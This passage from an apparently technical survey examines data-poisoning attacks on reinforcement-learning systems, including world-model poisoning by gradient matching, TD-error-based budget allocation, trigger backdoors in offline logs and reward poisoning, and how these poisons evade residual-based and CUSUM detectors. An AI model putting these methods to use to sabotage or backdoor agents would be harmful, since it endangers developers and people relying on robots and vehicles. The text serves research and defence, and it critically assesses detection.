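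An attacker can therefore look for a world model that is accurate on average but ranks actions badly. A defender who monitors only the average error may miss the attack.

### The attacker's access

Hu and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a world model on a large dataset and later fine-tunes it on data from a particular robot or simulator. In their main experiments, the developer trains the model on a million transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state, then fine-tunes it on a buffer of 5,000 more. The attacker can write to this buffer, for example through a compromised logging service, but may replace only the recorded next state, and in at most 10% of the transitions.

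The attacker also knows the victim's architecture, pretrained weights and fine-tuning loss, and can collect clean data from a copy of the environment. The attacker aims to lower the agent's return, the total reward it collects in an episode, and doesn't need the agent to behave in any particular way.

### Stage one: finding a harmful target model

SWAAP first looks for a target model, without considering which data would produce it. Let $J(P, \theta)$ be the return of a policy $\theta$, a rule for choosing actions, in an environment that follows the dynamics $P$. The attacker solves

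$$\min_{\psi}\; J\big(P, \theta^\star(\psi)\big) + \lambda L(P_\psi, P) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^\star(\psi) \in \arg\max_{\theta} J(P_\psi, \theta)$$

The policy $\theta^\star(\psi)$ is the one that performs best in the world model, and the first term is its return in the real environment. The second term, the model's average squared prediction error weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the target model close to the real dynamics.

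This is another bilevel problem, and differentiating through the victim's whole planning process would take too much computation. Hu and colleagues replace the inner maximisation with a constraint:

$$q(\psi, \theta) = \max_{\theta'} J(P_\psi, \theta') - J(P_\psi, \theta) \le 0$$

The quantity $q$ is how much better some other policy would perform in the world model. The search can now adjust the policy and the model together to find a policy that performs badly in reality and a world model, close to reality, in which no other policy performs better.

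To adjust the model, the attacker has to know how the return inside it depends on its parameters. Hu and colleagues derive this gradient for a model that predicts a probability for each possible next state:

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(R_t + \gamma V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big)\, \nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $V_{t+1}$ is the total reward expected from the next state onward. The formula weights each transition by the reward that follows it, so a step along the gradient makes the model predict rewarding transitions more often. TD-MPC2 predicts a single next state rather than a distribution, so the experiments use a version of the formula that differentiates the value of the predicted state directly.

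The search produces a series of candidate models, and the researchers pick as the target one that combines a low return with a small prediction error. Some of these targets are only loosely "close to the real dynamics". On humanoid-walk, a task in which a simulated human body has to walk, the agent's return was 868 with the clean model and 307 with the target model. The relative prediction error was 0.092 for the clean model and nearly twice as high, 0.174, for the target model.

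### Stage two: altering the recorded next states

In the second stage, the attacker tries to make fine-tuning move the victim toward the target model $P_{\hat\psi}$. The attacker selects the transitions whose recorded next states differ most from the target model's predictions, then adjusts those next states using gradient matching.

Two gradients enter the objective, both computed at the pretrained parameters $\psi_0$. $G_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient the victim would get from training on the target model's predictions, averaged over 50,000 clean transitions that the attacker has collected. $G_{\text{real}}$ is the gradient from the poisoned buffer. It includes the unaltered transitions, whereas the matching loss in *Witches' Brew* covers only the poisons. The attacker minimises

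$$(1-\alpha)\big(1 - \cos(G_{\text{real}}, G_{\text{target}})\big) + \alpha \sum_i \Big(\lVert \tilde{s}'_i - s'_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\psi_0}(s_i, a_i) - s'_i \rVert\Big)^2$$

where $s'_i$ is the true next state and $\tilde{s}'_i$ the altered one, and the sum runs over the altered transitions. The stealth weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between matching the gradient and controlling the size of the changes.

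#### What the penalty rewards

The clean model's natural error on a transition is $e = \lVert P_{\psi_0}(s, a) - s' \rVert$. The penalty is zero when the change has length $e$, so even a very high $\alpha$ fixes only the length of the change, and the attacker can still choose its direction.

Hu and colleagues say the penalty makes poisons less conspicuous to a defender who examines residuals. But it measures the distance from the true next state, which the defender doesn't have. The defender measures the residual, the distance from the reference model's prediction. If the change has length $e$ and makes an angle $\varphi$ with the direction from the true next state to the prediction, the residual is

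$$e\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\varphi}$$

| Direction of the change | Angle φ | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Straight toward the prediction | 0° | 0 |
| Partly toward it | 60° | $e$ |
| Perpendicular | 90° | $\sqrt{2}\,e \approx 1.41\,e$ |
| Directly away from it | 180° | $2e$ |

All four changes have a penalty of zero, but only the one at 60° leaves the residual unchanged in size. In a space with 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so a change chosen without regard to the prediction would raise the residual by about 41%. TD-MPC2 somewhat limits which changes an attacker can use, because it divides each latent state into groups of positive numbers, each summing to 1, and a defender could easily detect a record that broke this rule.

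The residual also limits what a poison can do. As in the two-parameter example, a poison with a residual of zero contributes no gradient at the start of fine-tuning, although it still removes the gradient that the genuine record would have contributed. A larger $e$ allows a larger change at no penalty, so this attack, like the regression attack of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, can do more where the clean model is less accurate.

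In the main experiments, the penalty is also the only control on the size of each change. The method includes a hard limit, but Hu and colleagues left it out because TD-MPC2's predictions always stay within a valid range. That doesn't guarantee that records altered by an attacker will stay within a valid range too.

### How much harm the attack did

The main experiments covered twelve simulated tasks, with 10% of the buffer altered and ten independent runs per task. The table shows seven of these tasks. In the "random target" column, the attacker skips stage one, builds a target by changing each number in the true next states by a random amount of up to 30%, and then runs stage two as usual. The next column gives the return when the agent uses the stage-one target model itself, which an attacker could achieve only by overwriting the victim's parameters.

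| Task | Return, clean model | Random target | Target model itself | SWAAP | Relative prediction error, clean and after SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 307 | 775 | 0.092, 0.110 |
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 270 | 478 | 0.052, 0.064 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 389 | 806 | 0.026, 0.036 |
| Pen-twirl (muscle-driven hand) | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,743 | 2,771 | 0.057, 0.101 |
| Push (robot arm) | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,464 | 1,641 | 0.080, 0.171 |
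| Soccer (robot arm) | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,555 | 1,479 | 0.033, 0.064 |
| Stack-cube (robot arm) | 170 | 137 | 106 | 141 | 0.044, 0.077 |

The median drop in return over all twelve tasks was about 11%, and the largest was a quarter, on dog-run. Hu and colleagues chose settings that favoured stealth, with $\alpha$ at 0.9 for most tasks and 0.99 for humanoid-walk and one other, so the method can do more damage than these figures show.

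#### Whether the learned target helps

The random targets test whether stage one makes the attack more harmful. SWAAP did clearly more harm than a random target in soccer and the five tasks that involve walking or running. In five others, including stack-cube, the difference is too small to interpret given the variation between runs. On Push, the random target did more harm, lowering the return to 1,476 compared with 1,641 for SWAAP, with about the same average deviation in the data. Hu and colleagues present SWAAP as stronger on Push than a simpler attack that nudges each next state toward lower value, but their random target was stronger than both.

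Poisoning toward a random target also lowered the return on humanoid-walk by 42 points, compared with 93 for SWAAP. Some of the damage evidently comes from disturbing the dynamics in almost any consistent way. The soccer result suggests the same, since the poisoned model did worse than the target it was supposed to approach.

In most tasks, though, fine-tuning moved the model only part of the way to the target. A stronger attack on humanoid-walk, which altered 30% of the buffer, reduced the relative distance to the target model from 0.15 to 0.11. Hu and colleagues regard this shortfall as the method's main bottleneck, because stage one selects a target model without accounting for how easily poisoned data can reproduce it.

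#### Which records, and how many

Choosing the transitions that disagree most with the target model lowered the return on humanoid-walk to 775, while choosing the same number at random lowered it to 822. Random selection therefore had about half the effect, roughly the same as the random target.

The next table shows how the return on humanoid-walk changed with the poisoning fraction at $\alpha = 0.9$.

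| Fraction altered | Transitions altered | Return | Relative prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 866 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 50 | 844 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 250 | 739 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 500 | 521 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 317 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 242 | 0.19 |

For the same task, the return at 10% is 521 here and 775 in the main results. Part of the difference comes from $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the penalty has nine times the weight of the matching term, and at 0.99 it has 99 times. The averaging also differs. The 775 is a mean over ten independent runs, with a standard deviation of 50 between them. The 521 has a standard deviation of 332 between single episodes, which does not measure how much the result would change if the researchers crafted the poisons and trained the victim again. The main results are therefore a safer guide to the size of the effect, and the sweep is useful mainly for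 its trend. The drop at 1% is too small to distinguish from chance.

Hu and colleagues also enlarged the buffer while keeping the number of poisons at 500. The return rose from 521 with 5,000 transitions to 540 with 10,000, 607 with 20,000 and 679 with 25,000. In the largest buffer the poisons made up only 2% of the data, yet the return was lower than the 739 recorded in the sweep with 250 poisons, which made up 5%. The number of poisons seems to matter as well as the fraction, as with the language-model backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A larger buffer may also help the attacker, who can pick the 500 most useful transitions from a larger pool.

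#### Planning further ahead

The damage depended heavily on how far ahead the agent planned. These are the returns on humanoid-walk when the planner considered 1,024 action sequences instead of the usual 512.

| Steps planned ahead | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 875 | 656 |
| 6 | 812 | 87 |
| 9 | 385 | 75 |

The attack removed a quarter of the return when the agent planned three steps ahead, and almost 90% when it planned six. Hu and colleagues describe the attack as slightly less effective at longer horizons. That fits some of the nine-step results, where the clean agent already performs badly, but not the six-step results. Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so errors build up along an imagined sequence. Wang and colleagues also found that deeper planning in their grid world amplified errors in the variables that mattered. The main experiments,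 which all planned three steps ahead, may therefore understate the risk to agents that rely on longer predictions.

### How visible the changes were

The paper mainly measures stealth by the average relative residual over the whole buffer. On humanoid-walk it was 0.090 both before and after poisoning, and on dog-run it rose from 0.051 to 0.052. But nine tenths of the buffer is unaltered, which dilutes any change. If every poison had a residual 41% above normal, the average would rise by only about 4%, from 0.090 to 0.094. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.005 between runs.

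The typical rise in an altered record's residual is ten times the rise in the average. On dog-run it is about 0.01, which is small. On cheetah-run the average went from 0.028 to 0.034, so the altered records' residuals must have risen by about 0.06, twice the average for clean data. A defender who checked records one at a time might have found many of these, but the average alone isn't enough to tell, because some clean records also have large residuals.

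#### A detector that adds up residuals

Hu and colleagues also tested a detector based on CUSUM, a standard method for finding small but persistent shifts in a series of measurements. It processes each trajectory (the transitions of one episode, in order) and keeps a running sum. If $x_t$ is the residual at step $t$ and $m$ is the median residual in clean data, then

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - m - \kappa)$$

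The allowance $\kappa$ keeps ordinary variation from adding up. The trajectory's score is the highest value $S_t$ reaches. The detector flags trajectories whose score exceeds a threshold, which should give false alarms on about 5% of clean trajectories.

| Task | Stealth weight α | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
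| Push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

On Push, the detector did no better than chance at the higher stealth weight, which is good evidence that the penalty hides the poisons from this detector. The test used 50 clean and 50 poisoned trajectories, so chance could move an AUC of 0.5 by about 0.11 in either direction. The humanoid-walk test used only ten of each, which widens the margin to about 0.26, so its AUC of 0.520 could come from a useless detector or a fairly good one.

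The detector may also be a weak test. On Push, the average residual was 0.381 at a stealth weight of $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.333 at $\alpha = 0.9$. If the altered tenth of the records accounts for the whole difference, the residuals of those records were about 0.48 higher at the lower weight, which is more than the average residual. Yet the detector flagged only 40% of the trajectories. It scores whole trajectories, so the many unaltered steps can hide a few large residuals.

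The researchers also projected the altered next states onto two dimensions, where they largely overlapped with the originals. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the altered states are indistinguishable from the originals, since a two-dimensional projection leaves out most of the variation among 512 numbers.

#### The same state recorded twice

A much simpler check would defeat the main attack when the data are in order. Each intermediate state in a trajectory appears twice, as the outcome of one step and as the start of the next, and the attack alters only the first copy. A defender could compare the two copies and find every altered record except any at the end of a trajectory, without using a model. The CUSUM detector also needs ordered trajectories, so any defender who can run it can make this comparison. Even in a shuffled buffer, an altered next state would no longer match any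 recorded starting state, as long as the buffer contains whole trajectories.

Hu and colleagues recognise the problem and offer a variant that changes both copies. It adds a term to the matching gradient so that the altered state also leads plausibly to the state after it. On humanoid-walk, with 5% of the transitions selected, this variant lowered the return to 784. They call it weaker than the main attack, but it achieved almost the same result with half the fraction of transitions selected.

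It was also more visible, with an average residual over the buffer of 0.102, compared with 0.090 for clean data in the main test. Each selected state affects two records, so about a tenth of the buffer changed, and the residuals of those records must have risen by about 0.12 on average, which would more than double a typical residual. The paper's strongest evidence of stealth therefore applies to a version of the attack that comparing neighbouring records would expose.

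#### Deviation after training

The fine-tuned model's relative prediction error was higher than the clean model's in all twelve tasks and more than twice as high in four. Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the poison, because the clean model was not fine-tuned. However, the researchers chose training settings under which fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data would not lower performance.

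They argue that monitoring after deployment comes too late, since the agent may already have behaved harmfully, but they do not claim that the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one. A developer can also test before deployment, by measuring prediction error on trusted data or by running the agent in a simulator and comparing its return with the previous version's. Like other availability attacks, this one degrades the performance that these tests measure.

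### A defence that made the attack stronger

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced TRIM, a defence that repeatedly refits a model to the points with the smallest errors. Hu and colleagues instead rank transitions by their residuals under a reference model and discard the 20% with the largest.

On humanoid-walk, with 10% of the buffer altered and $\alpha = 0.9$, the return was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poisons cause TRIM to remove clean transitions. If TRIM kept the poisons, many of them must have had ordinary residuals, so the optimiser must have moved their next states partly toward the model's prediction.

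A higher share of poisons is probably not the whole explanation. Even if all 1,000 discarded transitions were clean, the poison fraction would rise only from 10% to 12.5%, and in the sweep a poison fraction of 30% still left a return of 242. The choice of clean transitions to remove may matter more. TRIM first removes those with the largest residuals, which pull the model hardest toward the real dynamics.

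TRIM was also set to discard 20% of the data when only 10% was poisoned, so it removed at least 500 clean transitions even if it found every poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) had shown that TRIM depends on a correct estimate of the poisoned share, and that too high an estimate raises the error by removing legitimate points. Measuring how much of the fall to 183 came from this loss would require running TRIM on clean data. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 332 and 356.

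The same experiment gives the best evidence that gradient matching contributes to the attack. Hu and colleagues also copied the target model's predictions directly into the selected records, without matching gradients. The return was 727 without TRIM and 599 with it. Both attacks did more harm under the defence, but gradient matching did much more harm than copying. The copied predictions were slightly less conspicuous by the paper's measure, with an average residual of 0.087 compared with 0.090 for clean data.

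### Less knowledge and other victims

The main experiments are a worst case, since the attacker has the victim's exact weights. The attacker also edits latent states, which assumes that the buffer stores them. If the buffer stores camera images or sensor readings instead, the attacker must find a raw observation that the victim's encoder maps to the desired latent state.

Hu and colleagues tested a weaker attacker who knew neither the victim's parameters nor its later task. They crafted poisons as raw observations, using a surrogate trained only on the soccer task, and fine-tuned a multi-task victim. Its return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on Push, but the standard deviations, between 382 and 692, were larger than these drops. The test used $\alpha = 0.1$, the stealth weight at which the CUSUM detector performed well on Push. It shows that poisons may transfer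 to a different encoder, but not that they would be hard to detect if they did.

The attack also worked on DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features and plans toward a picture of the goal. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, altering 15% of the data lowered the success rate from 92% to 77%. Using the target model itself would have lowered it to 72%.

Two papers from September 2026 study attackers who supply the pretrained model instead of poisoning the victim's data. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier poisoning needed access to the fine-tuning data and mainly caused general failure. Their backdoor makes the agent take a chosen action when a particular object is in view. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted similar backdoors in two kinds of world model, DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel. When they compared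 four poisoned models with seven clean ones on clean data, three of the poisoned models had prediction and reconstruction errors within the normal range.

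## Poisoning offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed log of transitions and doesn't act in the environment until training is over. This avoids dangerous or expensive trial and error with robots and vehicles, but it also means the agent can't discover from experience that a record is false. Developers often train on logs that other people share. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the attacker supplies or processes the data.

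Hu and colleagues match gradients to poison a world model, and Yang and colleagues choose preference flips whose gradient shifts cancel the clean gradient. The attacks in this section don't match or cancel gradients. Global budget allocation and the critical-sample backdoor use gradients only to choose which transitions to alter or how to alter them. Zhou and colleagues' attack and the reward-poisoning attack don't use training gradients.

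### Temporal-difference error

Many offline methods learn a value function $Q(s, a)$, which estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. Each recorded transition gives an updated estimate of that value. The gap between the updated estimate and the original prediction is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

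Suppose the network predicts a value of 10 for an action. The logged reward is 2, and the best action in the next state has a predicted value of 12. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the updated estimate is $2 + 0.9 \times 12 = 12.8$, so the TD error is 2.8.

Training lowers $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$. If it treats the updated estimate as a fixed training target, as is usual, the gradient for one transition is

$$-\delta\, \nabla_\theta Q(s, a)$$

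A transition with a large TD error tends to move the parameters further, as a transition with a large residual does in a world model. Choosing such transitions is similar to ranking images by gradient norm, as Souri and colleagues do.

A value network can also overestimate actions that rarely appear in the log. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by lowering the values of such actions. BCQ and BEAR keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and IQL avoids evaluating actions that are not in the log. All four methods assume that nobody has tampered with the log.

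### One budget for the whole log

Most poisoning attacks apply the same perturbation bound to every altered example. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the total change across the log and let the attacker divide it unevenly. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the size of the change to transition $i$, the attacker solves

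$$\max_{\varepsilon}\; \sum_i |\delta_i|\, \varepsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \varepsilon_i^2 \le C$$

The sum on the left is based on the assumption that a unit of change does more harm where the TD error is larger. Because the budget $C$ limits the squared changes, doubling a change uses four times as much of the budget, which discourages the attacker from using it all on one transition.

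To solve the problem, subtract the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative for each $\varepsilon_i$ to zero:

$$|\delta_i| - 2\lambda \varepsilon_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon_i = \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}$$

The best changes are therefore proportional to the TD errors. Using the whole budget fixes $\lambda$ and gives

$$\varepsilon_i = \sqrt{C}\; \frac{|\delta_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}}$$

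Suppose a log has three transitions with TD errors of 1, 4 and 8, and the budget is 0.81. The square root of the budget is 0.9, and the square root of the sum of the squared TD errors is 9, so each change is a tenth of the corresponding TD error.

| Allocation | Changes | Weighted sum | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all three | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 6.75 | 0.52 |
| Equal for the top two | 0, 0.64, 0.64 | 7.64 | 0.64 |
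| All on the largest | 0, 0, 0.9 | 7.20 | 0.90 |
| Proportional to TD error | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 8.10 | 0.80 |

The proportional rule gives the highest sum, but only 6% more than an equal split between the top two transitions. Most of the gain in this example comes from choosing the right transitions, and the proportional rule's largest single change is bigger than the equal split's.

The rule sets only the size of each change. The attacker chooses the direction by following the gradient of the TD error with respect to the recorded values, so that each change increases the error.

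#### What the derivation assumes

The allocation is optimal for this sum, which is only a proxy for damage to the policy. Qiu and colleagues justify using it with influence functions, which estimate how the trained parameters would shift if one example were given slightly more weight. To make that shift proportional to the TD error, they ignore the curvature of the loss and assume that $\nabla_\theta Q$ varies little across transitions.

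Influence also describes the effect of giving an unaltered transition more weight, whereas the attacker alters the transition itself. If the attacker adds $\rho$ to a recorded reward, the gradient changes by $-\rho\,\nabla_\theta Q$ regardless of the TD error. The sum makes more sense as an estimate of how much the changes raise the training loss, provided a unit of change raises every TD error equally. A higher training loss does not always mean a worse policy, so experiments have to show whether the rule works.

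### Results on Walker2d

Qiu and colleagues compared global allocation with three simpler attacks on Walker2d, a task in which a simulated two-legged body has to walk. The random-noise attack does not use gradients. The random-subset attack follows the gradient but picks transitions at random. Local greedy picks the transitions with the highest TD errors and applies the same bound to each.

The table shows the return of an agent trained with CQL, averaged over five runs. Without poisoning, the return was 3718. Each setting has two numbers, apparently the fraction of transitions altered and the size of the change, and their product is about 0.005.

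| Setting | Random noise | Random subset | Local greedy | Global allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | 3152 | 2129 | 929 | 681 |
| 0.015, 0.33 | 3325 | 2658 | 859 | 924 |
| 0.02, 0.25 | 3084 | 2331 | 1417 | 795 |
| 0.025, 0.2 | 3493 | 3255 | 1803 | 1124 |
| 0.033, 0.15 | 3562 | 3369 | 2336 | 1491 |
| 0.05, 0.1 | 3619 | 3528 | 2626 | 2188 |
| 0.1, 0.05 | 3595 | 3412 | 2987 | 2693 |

In the top row, global allocation removed 82% of the return and the greedy attack removed 75%. As in the three-transition example, most of the damage came from the choice of transitions and the direction of the changes. Following the gradient on randomly chosen transitions was enough to remove 43%.

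The greedy attack did more harm than global allocation in the second row, with a return of 859 against 924, although Qiu and colleagues write that global allocation won in all configurations. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so this gap of 65 may be chance. The gap of 248 in the top row is also uncertain, since the returns do not rise steadily down either column. The gaps of more than 600 in the third to fifth rows are better evidence that global allocation does more harm, as is the fact that it did so in 27 of 28 comparisons across CQL, BCQ, BEAR and IQL.

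IQL was much harder to damage, losing at most 33% of its return while the other three algorithms lost more than 80%. In three of the seven IQL settings, the greedy attack did less harm than the random-subset attack, so a high TD error is not a reliable sign of a good transition to alter, at least for IQL.

### Large changes within a small total

A limit on the total change only loosely limits the largest single change. Under the proportional rule, the ratio of the largest change to an equal share is the same as the ratio of the largest TD error to the root-mean-square TD error. Suppose 999 transitions have a TD error of 1 and one has a TD error of 30. That one transition then receives 47% of the squared budget and changes about 22 times as much as it would under an equal split. A check on individual records might catch this change, which a check on the average could miss.

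The formula also alters, at least slightly, every transition whose TD error isn't zero. Unless the attacker separately limits the number of altered records, the poisoning fraction can approach 100%.

The Walker2d results fit the same concern. If each setting gives the fraction of transitions changed and the size of each change, the most damaging setting changes each selected transition ten times as much as the least damaging one. Its total squared change would also be ten times as large, so the table doesn't show how much of the extra damage comes from concentrating the changes in fewer transitions.

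The direction of the changes may also help a defender. This attack raises TD errors that were already high, whereas Hu et al. and Carnerero-Cano et al. try to keep the errors of their poisons ordinary. A defender with a value network trained on trusted data could check high-error transitions first, although some of these would be clean. According to the abstract, the changes evade statistical and spectral defences, but the paper reports no detection test. It lists Hopper and HalfCheetah among its tasks but reports results only for Walker2d.

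#### An attack with a limit on each change

Zhou and colleagues had already done severe damage while limiting every change. Their attack finds short sequences of behaviour that are rare in the log, such as a turn in a log of mostly straight driving. It nudges the recorded states and actions until the sequence resembles a common one, so the agent has fewer examples of the rare behaviour to learn from. Altering 1% of the data cut a CQL agent's return on Walker2d from 3132 to 438.

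That is lower than the 681 for global allocation, but the clean returns differ, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the result shows that an attacker can do great damage without concentrating the budget on a few very large changes.

Zhou and colleagues let each entry in a state or action vector change by up to 5% of that vector's largest entry, so small entries can change a lot relative to their size. If the largest entry in a state is 5, an entry of 0.1 may change by up to 0.25, more than twice its original value.

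Larger changes and more altered data both strengthened the attack. Raising the limit on changes from 5% to 25% lowered the return from 438 to 299, and raising the poisoning fraction from 1% to 5% lowered the return to 322.

They also tested a general anomaly detector, GradCon, with 5% of the data poisoned. It found about a quarter of the poisoned points, and only about 8% of the points it flagged were poisoned. This is some evidence that the attack is stealthy, but it covers only one detector, and GradCon doesn't check whether successive records fit together.

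### A backdoor in high-error transitions

A backdoor is meant to leave normal performance intact, unlike the attacks on offline learning described so far. According to *UBA-ORL* (2026), BAFFLE was the first attack to plant one through an offline log. It adds a trigger to some of the recorded observations, replaces the actions with those of a weak agent, and raises the rewards. An agent trained on the log learns that the bad action earns high rewards whenever the trigger is present. Backdoors do not always require false rewards. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted them in policies that imitate demonstrations and use no rewards.

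BAFFLE usually alters 10% of the log, choosing transitions at random. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) alters only the 5% of transitions with the highest TD errors under a value network trained on the clean log.

The trigger relies on measurements that normally vary together. The attacker sets one of them to its 95th percentile and leaves the others alone, so each measurement looks ordinary by itself but the combination is rare. For the action, the attacker starts from the recorded one and follows the value network's gradient a short way toward lower value. The new action is worse but still resembles the data, so CQL is less likely to penalise it. The attacker then pairs this action with a high reward.

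#### Normal performance at 5% and 10%

The next table gives the reward of a CQL agent without the trigger and with the trigger present at every tenth step.

| Task | Fraction altered | Reward without trigger | Reward with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5% | 3430 | 452 |
| Walker2d | 10% | 2382 | 213 |
| Hopper | 5% | 1941 | 33 |
| Hopper | 10% | 937 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 4726 | 2873 |
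| HalfCheetah | 10% | 4696 | 3106 |

In Hopper, where a one-legged body has to hop without falling, a clean agent earns a reward of about 2000. With 10% of the log altered, the agent earned only 937 without any trigger, low enough for an ordinary performance test to reveal a problem. The attacker gained nothing from the extra poisons, because the triggered reward was already down to 33 at 5%. In HalfCheetah, doubling the altered fraction hardly affected normal performance and made the backdoor slightly weaker.

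Normal performance depends on the design of the poisons as well as their number, so the collapse in Hopper doesn't make 5% a safe level for attackers in general. When Zhao and colleagues kept the fraction at 5% but set the trigger to the median value, as BAFFLE does, the normal reward fell to 978. They suggest that the agent confused ordinary states with triggered ones. When they instead used BAFFLE's method of generating actions, the normal reward was 997.

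The attack was also stronger when it poisoned transitions with high TD errors. In Walker2d, poisoning the 5% with the highest errors left a triggered reward of 452, compared with 1580 for the next 5% and 2972 for a random 5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger learning signal from high-error transitions. But the attack rewrites the action and the reward, which changes the TD error, so the original error can't be the whole explanation. High-error transitions may also come from moments when a bad action does more harm, such as when the body is close to falling.

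The backdoor was much weaker when the trigger appeared less often. When the trigger appeared at every twentieth step, the Walker2d reward was 3166, not far below normal. Showing it for five steps in a row lowered the reward to 1973. An attacker would therefore need repeated or sustained control over what the agent observes.

#### Traces in the log

Zhao and colleagues judge stealth by normal performance and by success against conservative algorithms, but they do not test a detector on the log. The method as they describe it leaves obvious traces. It sets one measurement to exactly the same value in 5% of the records, while sensor readings with many decimal places seldom repeat that often. It also alters only one of the two stored copies of a state, so comparing neighbouring records would expose it, as it would the main attack on world models.

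### When altered rewards can force a policy

An attacker who can change only rewards may be unable to force a particular policy with small changes. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when this is possible in linear Markov decision processes. In these processes, known features $\phi(s, a)$ describe each state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s, a) \cdot \theta$. The probabilities of the next states are also linear in the features.

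Their learner is online, so it keeps acting and updating its policy for $T$ episodes while the attacker alters the rewards it receives. The attack is considered small if the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average change per episode approaches zero.

The attacker looks for false reward weights that make the chosen policy best by the largest possible margin, $\epsilon^*$. The margin is the gap between the value of the chosen action and that of the best alternative, at the worst state the chosen policy visits. The false weights must leave the rewards for the chosen actions unchanged and stay within a size limit. A cheap attack exists if and only if

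$$\epsilon^* > 0$$

If the margin is positive, the attacker alters rewards only when the learner departs from the chosen policy. Each departure then looks like a loss of at least $\epsilon^*$. The number of departures is therefore at most the learner's total shortfall from the best policy divided by $\epsilon^*$, so a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall shrinks toward zero, departs less and less often.

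#### A possible target and an impossible one

Suppose there is one state and one decision per episode. Actions A and B give rewards of 0.5 and 0.75, and the attacker wants the learner to choose C, which gives 0.5. If each action has its own reward weight, the attacker can report a reward of 0.1 whenever the learner tries A or B, which makes C better by 0.4. If the learner's total shortfall over $T$ episodes is at most $\sqrt{T}$, it chooses A or B at most 250 times in 10,000 episodes and 2,500 times in a million. The maximum share of episodes in which the attacker has to change the reward therefore falls from 2.5% to 0.25%.

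Now suppose that the features of C are 40% of A's plus 40% of B's. Its reward must then be

$$r_C = 0.4\,(r_A + r_B)$$

To leave C at 0.5, the false rewards for A and B must add up to 1.25, so at least one must be 0.625 or more. The best possible margin is therefore $0.5 - 0.625 = -0.125$, and no attack that uses little poison can force C. Lu and colleagues' threshold for supervised learning measures how much poison is needed to reach a target model, whereas here the target is out of reach because of how the features relate the rewards to one another.

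If the margin is negative, no attack can succeed against every no-regret learner with little tampering. The proof shows only that one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists such attacks, so the attacker might still succeed against another learner.

The result on how much an attacker must change the rewards does not carry over directly to a fixed log. An online learner tries the unwanted actions less and less, but in a log their share is fixed, so an attacker who has to alter the reward for each of them must make a total change proportional to the size of the log. The limit set by the features can still apply. In the second example, a least-squares fit of the linear model to non-negative rewards could never rank C above both A and B.

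#### Testing the condition

Real control tasks are not linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to produce features that make the tasks approximately linear. Because training is random, the same task gave features with positive margins in some runs and negative margins in others. For each of three tasks, they collected 100 sets of features of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

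In Half-Cheetah, the attacker wanted the robot to run backwards. The attack succeeded in all 100 versions with a positive margin and failed in 91 of the 100 without one. In MountainCar, the attacker's goal was to make the car climb the opposite hill, and the condition correctly predicted success in 98% of cases and failure in 88%. In Pendulum, the goal was to hold the pendulum at a right angle, and the corresponding figures were 97% and 93%.

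Since Half-Cheetah produced both kinds, a negative margin describes one set of features and one target policy, not the robot or task as a whole. The researchers therefore offer no guarantee for the original environment. Margins close to zero are also unreliable. In separate tests on artificial problems with margins within 0.1 of zero, prediction accuracy fell from 98% to 60% as noise in the reward weights increased. Even small errors in the features often changed the sign of the margin.

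## Detecting poisoned data and poisoned models

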